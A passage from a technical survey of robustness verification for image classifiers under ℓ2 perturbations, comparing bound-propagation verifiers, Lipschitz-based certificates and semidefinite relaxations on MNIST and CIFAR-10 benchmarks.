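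The running times fit this explanation. On the MNIST ConvLarge, the three search-based verifiers averaged between 304 and 309 seconds per image, about the full limit. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues reran β-CROWN and BICCOS on all nine networks with a 150-second limit. Both averaged exactly 150 seconds on this network, so they ran out of time on every image. Compared with the earlier results, scores rose by 2.5 to 3 points on the MLP and changed by at most one point on the other networks. The 2026 experiments used newer GPUs, which may have made up for the shorter limit, so this comparison doesn't show how much extra time would help.

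Chiu and colleagues attribute the failure at larger radii to the number of unstable neurons. This is very plausible, but neither paper reports how many neurons were unstable or how many subproblems the verifiers solved. The search-based verifiers were also run on each network at only one radius, so the results don't show at what radius search stops working.

### Updating limits during the search

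A split should also tighten the limits on other neurons, but verifiers usually keep the limits from before the search. *Clip-and-Verify* attributes this to the time needed to recompute them all, which can be 10 seconds per subproblem on one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, the same sizes as in CNN-A. At that rate, a verifier solving subproblems one at a time would finish about 30 in 300 seconds.

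The paper's alternative reuses the linear bounds from the first pass. Each hidden neuron has a bound of the form a·x + c, and each split adds a linear constraint that removes part of the input set. The verifier minimises the old bound over the part that remains. With one constraint and a box-shaped input set, it only has to choose a single multiplier, much like β, and it can find the best one exactly by sorting at most n candidate values. A faster variant shrinks the input box to fit the constraint and re-evaluates every old bound on the smaller box. On the same network, this kind of re-evaluation takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

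On some benchmarks, the method reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%, or 25-fold. If the number doubles with every split, that reduction offsets fewer than five levels of splitting, which would make little difference to a problem that needs 29 levels.

Recomputing the limits after a split could help more for a ball than for a box. In the thresholded example from the last section, the sum S of ReLU(xᵢ − 1) over 100 neurons is at most 0.5 at radius 1.5, but the linear upper bound is 27.5. Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron and considers the case where it is on, so x₁ ≥ 1. With the old limits, the bound falls only to 26.6. But x₁ ≥ 1 leaves an attacker a budget of at most √(1.5² − 1²) ≈ 1.12 for the other 99 inputs, and recomputing the limits with this smaller budget lowers the bound to about 6.5. In a box, x₁ ≥ 1 would not restrict the other inputs.

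When the neuron is off, however, the bound is 27.2 whether or not the verifier updates the limits, because the whole budget is still available. The clipping theorems are for boxes, but the calculation for a single constraint also works for a ball if one changes the norm.

### What do cutting planes add?

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation can violate. Adding it removes impossible combinations of neuron values without splitting the problem.

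Cuts usually involve a variable sᵢ for each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A neuron with upper limit u has an output of at most u·sᵢ. The relaxation allows sᵢ to be any fraction between 0 and 1, so every neuron can be slightly on at the same time. In the thresholded example at radius 1.5, u is 0.5 and no input can switch on more than two neurons. This gives a valid cut:

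s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀ ≤ 2.

Therefore S ≤ 0.5 × 2 = 1. This one inequality lowers the bound from 27.5 to 1, which a few splits could not do. If the margin is 5 − S, this kind of cut raises the certified radius from 1.09 to about 2.24, half the true radius of 4.47. The cut is less useful at larger radii. At ρ = 4, up to 15 neurons can be on at once and u is 3, so the cut gives only S ≤ 45, while the true maximum is 4.

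Such cuts are hard to find. GCP-CROWN gets them from a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, which handles problems where some variables must be whole numbers. BICCOS (branch-and-bound inferred cutting planes) also derives them from the search. For example, once the verifier has certified every input that switches on neurons 3, 8 and 20 together, it can add s₃ + s₈ + s₂₀ ≤ 2 to exclude that combination from the rest of the search. In the thresholded example, a cut that is valid for the whole enclosing box would not help, because all 100 neurons can be on at a corner of the box. Chiu and colleagues therefore added the ℓ2 constraint to the MIP problem so that the cuts would reflect the ball.

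Cutting planes gave small gains over β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN certified 5 percentage points more on the MLP and 3.5 more on the MNIST ConvSmall, but at most one more on each of the other seven networks. BICCOS certified 2 points more than β-CROWN on the MLP and at most one more on each of the others. On each CIFAR-10 network, cutting planes added at most two images out of 200.

Even these modest gains are uncertain. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues left GCP-CROWN out because its cut generation "cannot generate proper cuts" for ℓ2 perturbations. They don't reconcile this with the 2025 experiments, in which GCP-CROWN scored highest among the three search-based verifiers on two networks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much well-chosen ℓ2 cuts could achieve.

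### Could a verifier gain as much by solving the relaxation exactly?

α-CROWN solves the triangle relaxation only approximately, so its low scores might come from poor optimisation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* tests this explanation directly. Salman and colleagues show that on ReLU networks, a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and several methods based on dual problems, can never give a better bound than the exact solution of the triangle relaxation.

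LP-All computes this exact solution by solving two optimisation problems for every hidden neuron and one for each rival class. Salman and colleagues ran it on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time.

LP-All certified more images than a fast dual method, but it still missed many robust ones. One test used an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the same sizes as the MLP in the ℓ2 benchmark. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the dual method certified 28.7% of images and LP-All certified 38.4%, while an attack showed that at most 84.1% were robust. An exact MIP verifier, given an hour per image, certified 65.6%. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27.2 of the 45.7 percentage points between LP-All and the attack bound, and a weak attack can explain only the rest.

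The same experiments show that the barrier depends on training. When a network with this architecture was trained on the relaxation's bounds, LP-All certified 82.8% at the same radius, close to the exact figure of 85.6%.

All of these experiments use ℓ∞, but the theory requires only that the input set be convex, so the limit applies to ℓ2 balls as well. In the 2025 benchmark, Chiu and colleagues ran LP-All with the exact ball as its input constraint, which strictly makes it a second-order cone program rather than a linear program. It raised the score from 1.5% to 9% on the MLP and from 0% to 10% on the MNIST ConvSmall. On CNN-C it certified 24.5%, the same as α-CROWN, and took nearly 200 times as long. Its bounds there may well have been tighter, but not by enough to change the score. On the MLP, ConvSmall and CNN-C respectively, LP-All closed 14%, 12% and 0% of the gap to the attack upper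 bound, while search closed 75%, 23% and 51%.

In the thresholded example at radius 1.5, solving the triangle relaxation exactly still gives an upper bound of 27.5. The solver sets every xᵢ to 0.15, which is allowed because the input's length is 0.15 × √100 = 1.5. Every pre-activation is then −0.85, so every neuron in the real network outputs 0. But the triangle's upper line has a height of 0.275 at −0.85, and the solver can use that height as the neuron's output. One hundred such outputs add up to 27.5. These outputs are impossible in the real network, but the relaxation permits them because each neuron's triangle has to cover pre-activations up to 0.5.

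To get past the barrier, a verifier cannot rely only on a separate relaxation for each neuron. Branch and bound removes the triangle relaxations one at a time, and cutting planes add constraints that link neurons. Salman and colleagues list other approaches outside their framework, including semidefinite relaxations, bounds based on Lipschitz constants, and randomized smoothing.

### Networks without Lipschitz regularisation

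Retraining for a small Lipschitz constant might have produced networks that are unusually hard for bound propagation. Five networks that Chiu and colleagues (2026) added from earlier work, trained without a Lipschitz penalty, provide a partial check. Two have the same layers as the MNIST ConvSmall, and three the same as CNN-A. The products of their layers' spectral norms range from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.79 to 5.13 for the nine retrained networks. The time limit was 150 seconds.

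| Network and radius | Accuracy without attack | Attack upper bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98.5% | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary training, 8/255 | 80.5% | 75.5% | 5% | 24% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 70.5% | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
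| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 60.5% | 53% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% |

α-CROWN again certifies at most 5% of images, so its failure isn't peculiar to the retrained networks. The adversarially trained MNIST network is the clearest case. PGD couldn't change a single correct prediction, yet α-CROWN certified nothing and BICCOS certified seven images. A stronger verifier in the same paper certifies 96.5%, so almost all of this shortfall is looseness.

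Search closes 21% to 29% of the gap on four of the five networks, about as much as on retrained networks of similar size. On the fifth, the adversarially trained MNIST network, it closes less than 4%. Cutting planes add one percentage point (two images) on every network. The radii also differ between the two sets of networks, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the training method affects these verifiers.

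### Does anyone else test verifiers under ℓ2?

Huan Zhang co-wrote both benchmark papers and the papers that introduced α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and LP-All. The group is unlikely to have misconfigured its own tools, but the comparison includes no verifier of this kind from an independent team. No image is larger than 32 × 32 pixels, and neither benchmark paper reports error bars.

The annual competition VNN-COMP provides independent evidence because its organisers run every tool on shared benchmarks and equally priced hardware. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, won both tracks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

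Search helps on some of these problems. On a benchmark of 60 problems with ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset, α,β-CROWN proved 27. SuperSimple, an entry that runs PGD and α-CROWN without search, proved none.

The networks in that benchmark were trained to be easy to certify under ℓ∞. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it timed out on 1.3% to 14.3% of them. For CIFAR-10, timeouts were rarer at radius 8/255 than at 2/255 because the networks trained for the larger radius have tighter bounds. The difference from ℓ2, where the same techniques leave most images on ConvLarge undecided, is therefore due to training as well as the shape of the perturbation set.

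None of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe identifies its input set as an ℓ2 ball. The file formats make it unlikely that the others include many ℓ2 balls. Of the 30 benchmarks, 26 come in an older format that couldn't express linear arithmetic constraints, let alone the quadratic constraint that defines a ball. Designers could get around this by building the constraint into the network, as a benchmark on power grids does with trigonometric functions. The other four come only in a newer format that allows nonlinear operations, and the organisers have not yet published descriptions of them.

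The closest match is a distribution-shift benchmark that checks an MNIST classifier over a "ball" of latent vectors. This practical use motivates much of the work on ℓ2. The ball is probably a box, though, because the description doesn't specify a norm and the benchmark also comes in the older format.

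## When does a simple Lipschitz bound do better?

A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on how much a network can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the simplest one multiplies the bounds for each layer. On all nine networks that Chiu and colleagues retrained, it certifies more images than α-CROWN, and on eight of them it also beats every search-based verifier. It takes about a second to compute for the largest network and ignores which neurons are on or off. It certifies no images on networks whose training did not limit stretching.

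### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a network if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of class scores by more than Ld. The margin against a rival class is c·f(x), where c has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so its length is √2. For every input x within ρ of the image x̂,

|c·f(x) − c·f(x̂)| ≤ ‖c‖₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ρ.

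The margin stays positive as long as √2Lρ is smaller than its value at x̂. If m is the margin over the runner-up class, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

m / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 allows for an attacker who lowers the correct score and raises the rival's at the same time. If the score vector moves by 1, the correct score can fall by 0.71 while the rival's rises by 0.71, so the margin shrinks by 1.41. Brau and colleagues give the same certificate for other norms. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because both scores can change by the full amount.

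Once L is known, certifying an input takes one evaluation of the network, to compute the margin m. But a large margin does not ensure robustness if L is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 is certified on the same image to a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

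### Multiplying spectral norms

The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. LipNaive, the baseline in the 2025 benchmark, uses it to bound the margin:

c·f(x) ≥ c·f(x̂) − ρ · ‖cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾‖₂ · ‖W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾‖₂ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂.

The formula comes from following a ball through the network. The first layer turns the input ball into an ellipsoid whose longest half-axis is at most ρ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂, so a ball of that radius encloses it. The ReLUs never move two values further apart, so their outputs fit in a ball of the same radius around the ReLU outputs for x̂. Each later layer multiplies the radius by its spectral norm. The formula merges c into the last layer, which gives a bound at least as tight as the one with √2L.

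This suits ℓ2 because the neurons in a layer continue to share one budget, so the bound avoids the √n loss.

The simple Lipschitz bound also loses precision by replacing an ellipsoid with a ball, which treats every direction as if the layer stretched it as much as the most stretched direction. It assumes that the most stretched direction leaving one layer is the direction the next layer stretches most, and it doesn't account for neurons that are off.

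These losses grow slowly with the radius. Let K be the product that multiplies ρ in the formula. The true minimum margin lies between m − Kρ and m, so the bound is at most Kρ too low. Doubling the radius doubles this limit, whereas the sum of triangle gaps in a ReLU network can grow by a factor of four or more.

### Where the two bounds cross

The thresholded example from earlier shows both behaviours. S(x) is the sum of ReLU(xᵢ − 1) over 100 neurons, and the ball is centred at zero. The first layer has a spectral norm of 1, and the output weights are 100 ones, a vector of length 10. Since S is zero at the centre, the Lipschitz bound is

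S(x) ≤ 10ρ.

Linear bound propagation gives a bound of zero up to ρ = 1 and 55(ρ − 1) after that. It equals the Lipschitz bound at ρ = 55/45 ≈ 1.22. Below this radius, propagation is tighter because it can prove that most or all of the neurons' outputs are small. Above it, the Lipschitz bound is tighter because it accounts for the limited perturbation budget that the 100 neurons share.

At ρ = 4, the true maximum is 4, the Lipschitz bound is 40 and the propagated bound is 165. From ρ = 20 onwards, the true maximum is 10ρ − 100, so the Lipschitz bound stays 100 too high, while the error of the propagated bound keeps growing.

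If the margin is some starting value minus S(x), the better method depends on that value.

| Margin at the centre | True robust radius | Certified by linear bound propagation | Certified by the Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.47 | 1.09 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 20 | 8.94 | 1.36 | 2 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 1.91 | 5 |

Each extra unit of margin adds 1/10 to the Lipschitz radius but only 1/55 to the propagated one. Training that produces larger margins without raising the Lipschitz constant therefore increases the Lipschitz radius much more than the propagated one.

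The global Lipschitz bound is loose at small radii because it has to hold around every possible input, including those where all 100 neurons are on. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* tightens the bound by first using interval limits to remove neurons that stay off throughout the ball. In the example, this would give the exact answer of zero up to ρ = 1.

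### What does the product certify in practice?

The table gives the Lipschitz scores on the nine retrained networks, at the same radii as before. The products of spectral norms come from the 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues, and the scores from the 2025 one. The last two columns are for LipSDP, a method for bounding the Lipschitz constant that takes more computation. A dash means LipSDP would have taken too long.

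| Network | Product of spectral norms | Attack upper bound | LipNaive | LipSDP, two layers at a time | LipSDP, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 0.98 | 54% | 29% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 1.14 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 78% | 78.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 1.21 | 84% | 77% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 0.99 | 55.5% | 39% | 39% | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 1.53 | 59.5% | 33% | – | – |
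| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 1.06 | 47% | 36.5% | 37% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 1.52 | 52.5% | 33% | 33.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 0.79 | 50.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 5.13 | 72.5% | 47.5% | – | – |

LipNaive certifies 77% of images on the MNIST ConvLarge, where α-CROWN and all the search-based verifiers certify none. On the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge it certifies 47.5%, compared with 6% for the best search-based verifier. Computing the norms for that network takes 1.2 seconds and only has to be done once for all images, while α-CROWN takes 47 seconds per image.

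Search does better than LipNaive only on the MLP, the smallest network, by up to 12 percentage points. On CNN-C, the next smallest, LipNaive does better than the best search by only one image out of 200.

LipNaive certifies 0% of images on the five networks without Lipschitz regularisation because their products are too large. The smallest is 325, for a CIFAR-10 network tested at radius 8/255. The certificate then requires a margin of about 14.4, so the network would have to assign its top class nearly two million times the probability of its second. An ordinarily trained MNIST network has a product of 1,132 and would need a margin of about 240 at radius 0.15. Merging c into the last layer can lower these requirements, but not by enough to certify any images.

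The zeros show how loose the product is on these networks. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, a stronger verifier proves 96.5% of images robust at radius 0.25, so the margin must change far less around those images than a product of 514 allows.

### Does a better Lipschitz constant help?

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) searches for a smaller valid Lipschitz constant by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. It can account for cases where the layers' worst directions don't line up.

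Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the layer after the ReLUs multiplies the first neuron by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But the second layer cancels the first layer's scaling, so the network never increases the distance between two inputs. LipSDP finds the correct Lipschitz constant, 1, here.

On the retrained networks, treating two layers at a time adds at most half a percentage point, and treating the whole network adds one to two points where the computation is feasible. On the MNIST ConvSmall network, the whole-network version takes 0.9 hours, compared with 0.1 seconds for LipNaive.

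Chiu and colleagues conclude that relying only on a Lipschitz constant can be too conservative, even when training has kept the constant small. The small gains from LipSDP support this, since they suggest that multiplying the norms isn't the main source of looseness on these networks. The constant still has to hold over the whole input space, and LipSDP is itself only a relaxation.

LipSDP should have more room to tighten the bound for networks with products in the hundreds, because the simple product is so loose there. Neither paper reports a LipSDP score for any of these networks. The experiment looks feasible, since two of them have the same layers as the MNIST ConvSmall, which the whole-network version could handle.

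### Did retraining favour the Lipschitz bound?

The retraining loss penalised the network's spectral norm, which LipNaive multiplies by the radius. So LipNaive's scores of 29% to 77.5% on this benchmark don't show how it would do on an arbitrary network, and it can score as low as zero, as it did in five cases.

The 2025 appendix describes all the retrained networks as 1-Lipschitz, meaning they never increase the distance between two inputs. But the products exceed 1 for six of the nine networks, and the largest is 5.13, for the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge. Each product is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so these six may still be 1-Lipschitz, but the products don't prove that they are.

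Retraining also lowered accuracy. The retrained CNN-A classifies 62% of images correctly, and 55.5% under attack at radius 24/255. An adversarially trained network with the same layers classifies 70.5% correctly, and 63.5% under attack at the larger radius of 32/255. The adversarially trained network therefore appears more robust when tested with attacks, but LipNaive certifies none of its images, compared with 39% for the retrained network.

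Someone who needs a classifier with proofs can legitimately choose a network that suits the verifier. Researchers do the same for ℓ∞ when they train networks on interval bounds. But a fair comparison of verifiers would require training a separate copy of each network for each method, and the benchmark includes none trained on linear bounds.

Training on a convex relaxation reached 51.09% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, which suggests that such copies could do well. LipNaive certifies only 33% to 39.5% on the five retrained networks tested at the smaller radius of 24/255. The architectures and test sets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that the retrained networks are far from the best that training for a certificate can achieve.

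### Training for a larger certificate

The certified radius is m/(√2L), so training can target it directly. To certify an image at radius ε, the margin m must exceed √2Lε, and one common loss penalises any shortfall.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson build the target into the network's output instead. They add an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε, then train with the usual classification loss. If the artificial class doesn't have the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius ε.

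Box constraint propagation (BCP), the 2020 method of Lee and colleagues, trains on the worst scores over the points that lie in both a ball and a box. In the thresholded example, the ball limits the sum of the ReLU outputs to 10ρ. The box limits each output to ρ − 1, and so their sum to 100(ρ − 1). The box gives the tighter limit up to ρ ≈ 1.11, and the ball gives the tighter limit for larger ρ.

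With a margin of 5, BCP would certify a radius of 1.05, close to the 1.09 from linear bound propagation. With a margin of 20, it would certify 2, the same as the Lipschitz bound. The neurons in this example are all alike, so the intersection is no better than the tighter of the two sets. When some neurons have much narrower ranges than others, the intersection can be better than either set alone.

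On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Lee and colleagues reached about 51% verified accuracy, roughly matching the convex relaxation from 2018. Later work has mostly built the Lipschitz limit into the layers.

### Networks with Lipschitz-bounded layers

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, and L = 1 holds by construction. Brau and colleagues divide the methods for building such layers into three families:

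- Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves the length of every vector. The matrices end up only approximately orthogonal.
- Parameterisation trains unrestricted numbers and converts them into a valid matrix by a fixed formula. For example, the exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ.
- Manifold optimisation starts from orthogonal matrices and uses training steps that keep them orthogonal.

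Orthogonal matrices are useful because they don't shrink any direction. A spectral norm of 1 limits only the largest stretch, so a layer with that norm may still shrink the directions that separate the classes, which lowers the margin without improving the certificate.

ReLU can still lose some of the signal because it sets negative values to zero. A stack of norm-limited layers with ReLUs can't represent the absolute value function without shrinking its gradient. Some designs therefore use activations such as GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups and so preserves the vector's ℓ2 norm. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are another way around the problem.

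Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from becoming larger. They attribute much of the difficulty of scaling to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal, which their design reduces in two ways.

First, LipNeXt uses manifold optimisation. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A. This product is always orthogonal, but the exponential takes a lot of computation. Because the steps are small, a few terms of its power series are enough, and the smallest steps use only I + A + A²/2. The approximation errors accumulate, so the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

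Second, LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

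With this design, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At radius 1, these networks had up to 8% higher verified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues also report the best accuracy and verified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They report that the gains had not levelled off as the networks grew.

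A radius of 1 on ImageNet is less demanding than it sounds because the images are large. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.66 of an 8-bit intensity level. A radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 allows nearly the same change, 0.65 of a level.

More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to verified accuracy. Lipschitz bounds have had less success with transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to the tutorial, no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

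A Lipschitz certificate also depends on calculating L correctly. The power method, a standard way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching from above. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for the networks of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 for a model that had adversarial examples within that radius. This shows that flawed code can produce false certificates, though it doesn't show that the published scores are wrong.

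Randomised smoothing is a probabilistic alternative that gives a related certificate. It averages the classifier's votes over noisy copies of the image, and this average, suitably rescaled, has a Lipschitz constant set by the noise level. The method works with any classifier but needs many evaluations of the network for each image.

### Is bound propagation meaningless at radius 1?

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) consider only ℓ∞ in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks. They argue that bound propagation would have to replace an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 with the full range of possible images, from 0 to 1 in every pixel, which would make the results meaningless.

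A simple Lipschitz bound does better than pure interval propagation when the ℓ2 budget is large enough to move any single pixel anywhere between 0 and 1. Interval propagation replaces the ℓ2 ball with a separate range for each pixel, and at that budget every range runs from 0 to 1. The verifier therefore starts from the same ranges whatever the original image was.

But a verifier can bound the first layer over the ℓ2 ball directly. For example, a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of 1/28 has a weight vector of length 1. Its pre-activation has a range of width 28 over all possible images. Over a ball of radius 1, the dual norm gives the exact range, which has width 2. Linear bound propagation can use this step for every neuron, because it carries each bound back to the input before minimising over the ball.

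In a direct counterexample from the 2025 benchmark, verifiers that combine linear bounds with search certify 36% to 41% of images for the MNIST MLP at radius 1.0. Without search, α-CROWN certifies only 1.5%, so the practical worry is partly justified, though the stated reason is wrong.

Mao and colleagues also write that no scalable deterministic method of certified training exists for norms other than ℓ∞. They cite ℓ2 work on a network with 192 hidden neurons and semidefinite methods tested on toy data as support. They don't mention Lipschitz-bounded networks, which certify ℓ2 robustness deterministically and had been scaled to ImageNet by 2023. The claim is more defensible if it refers only to training on interval bounds, the approach behind most of the methods in their benchmark. Zhu and colleagues had estimated that such training would perform much worse than the alternatives for ℓ2 on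 CIFAR-10.

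## How does SDP-CROWN put the ℓ2 ball back into bound propagation?

SDP-CROWN combines the ℓ2 ball used in Lipschitz bounds with linear bound propagation's information about which neurons are on or off. Lipschitz bounds don't use that information, and standard linear bound propagation replaces the ball with a box at every ReLU layer. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes from α-CROWN but gives each layer a new offset, which only has to make the linear bound valid inside a ball. The formula for this offset comes from semidefinite relaxation, an older and much slower way to verify networks.

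### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from three conditions that together define y = ReLU(z):

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(y − z) = 0.

The third condition makes y equal to either 0 or z, and the other two ensure that it is the larger. Only the third is hard, because it contains products of variables. The relaxation treats every product as a new variable. It puts the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs in one vector v, and replaces the matrix vvᵀ, which holds all their products, with an unknown matrix M. Every condition is then linear in the entries of M.

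The exact problem is hard because M must have rank one, as any matrix of the form vvᵀ does. The relaxation drops this constraint and requires only that M be positive semidefinite, meaning that M = VVᵀ for some matrix V with any number of columns. Minimising a linear function over such matrices is a semidefinite program, and a solver can find its global minimum.

In geometric terms, the relaxation replaces each number with a vector. A fixed vector e of length 1 represents the number 1, and the value of any other quantity is the component of its vector along e. If a neuron's pre-activation has the value z and its vector has length s, the product condition puts the output vector on a sphere, and the largest output it allows is

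(z + s)/2.

The real ReLU is (z + |z|)/2. The relaxed output matches it when the vector lies along e, because then s = |z|. Any component perpendicular to e makes s larger than |z|, so the relaxed output is too high.

An ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of these sideways components across all neurons. For −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(xₙ) on a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, their lengths sᵢ satisfy s₁² + … + sₙ² ≤ ρ². Each ReLU output is at most sᵢ, so the outputs add up to at most ρ√n. This bound is exact, while the one from linear bound propagation is looser by a factor of (1 + √n)/2.

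The same happens with two neurons whose pre-activations are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where the margin is the negative of the sum of their ReLUs. Raghunathan and colleagues use this pair to illustrate the joint limits on neurons.

| Permitted inputs | True minimum | Linear bound propagation | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ball of radius 1 | −2 | −2.41 | −2, exact |
| ℓ∞ box of radius 1 | −2 | −3 | −2.41 |

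The semidefinite relaxation also tightens bounds for ℓ∞ boxes, although less. For one layer with n inputs, n neurons and random weights of 1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation's bound grows at least like n² under ℓ∞, while the semidefinite bound grows at most like n^1.5. So tracking neurons jointly can tighten the bound by a factor of order √n under ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2.

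The relaxation is usually loose in deeper networks. Richard Zhang, a co-author of both SDP-CROWN papers, states in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) that it is exact only if every vector in the solution lies along e. For a modified version of the attack problem, he proves that this condition generally holds with one hidden layer, under mild conditions, and explains why it usually fails with several.

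Deep networks also need separate limits on the hidden neurons to keep the vectors short. Raghunathan and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with three hidden layers at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The semidefinite relaxation certified 82% of the test images, the triangle relaxation certified none, and PGD found errors on 9%. Without the limits on hidden neurons, the semidefinite relaxation certified less than 10%.

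### Why does it only work on small networks?

The matrix M has a row and a column for every input and every neuron. For an MNIST network with 200 ReLUs, it has nearly a million entries. For the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, it would have about 4.3 billion. Storing them at standard precision would take 34 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes of memory on the GPU used in the 2025 experiments.

Time grows faster than memory. Chiu and colleagues describe the running time of existing semidefinite verifiers as roughly cubic in the number of neurons, n, so doubling the neurons multiplies the time by about eight. General-purpose solvers can take time proportional to n⁶ in the worst case. Raghunathan and colleagues spent about 25 minutes per image on the four-layer network above.

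*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) reduces memory use to an amount proportional to the number of activations. Its solver never stores M and uses only forward and backward passes through the network. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it raised verified accuracy from 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network. Even with such solvers, Chiu and colleagues judge semidefinite verifiers prohibitively slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

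BM-Full, the semidefinite verifier in the 2025 benchmark, saves memory another way. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) writes M as UUᵀ, where U has at most ten columns. For the network with 200 ReLUs, U has fewer than 10,000 entries, while M has about 485,000 distinct ones. M is then automatically positive semidefinite, but the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there can't be used to certify robustness, because the true minimum could be lower.

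The certificate therefore comes from the dual problem. The solver also produces a multiplier for each constraint, and a formula turns any multipliers with the right signs into a valid lower bound, with a penalty if they don't quite satisfy the dual constraints. If the penalty is large, the method adds a column to U and continues. Stopping early gives a weaker but still valid bound, provided that the assumed limit on the size of M holds and the arithmetic is accurate, so it can't explain why the 2026 attack upper bound on the MNIST MLP is below the share that BM-Full had certified.

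"Full" means the method also uses the tightest bounds on hidden neurons that the triangle relaxation can give. Chiu and Zhang tested it under ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, taken from Salman and colleagues. The counts in the table are out of 1,000 images.

| Training and radius | Not broken by PGD | BM-Full | Without limits on hidden neurons | α,β-CROWN, up to 300 s | Triangle relaxation, solved exactly |
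|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 248 | 11 |
| Ordinary, 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 797 | 728 |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 124 | 37 |

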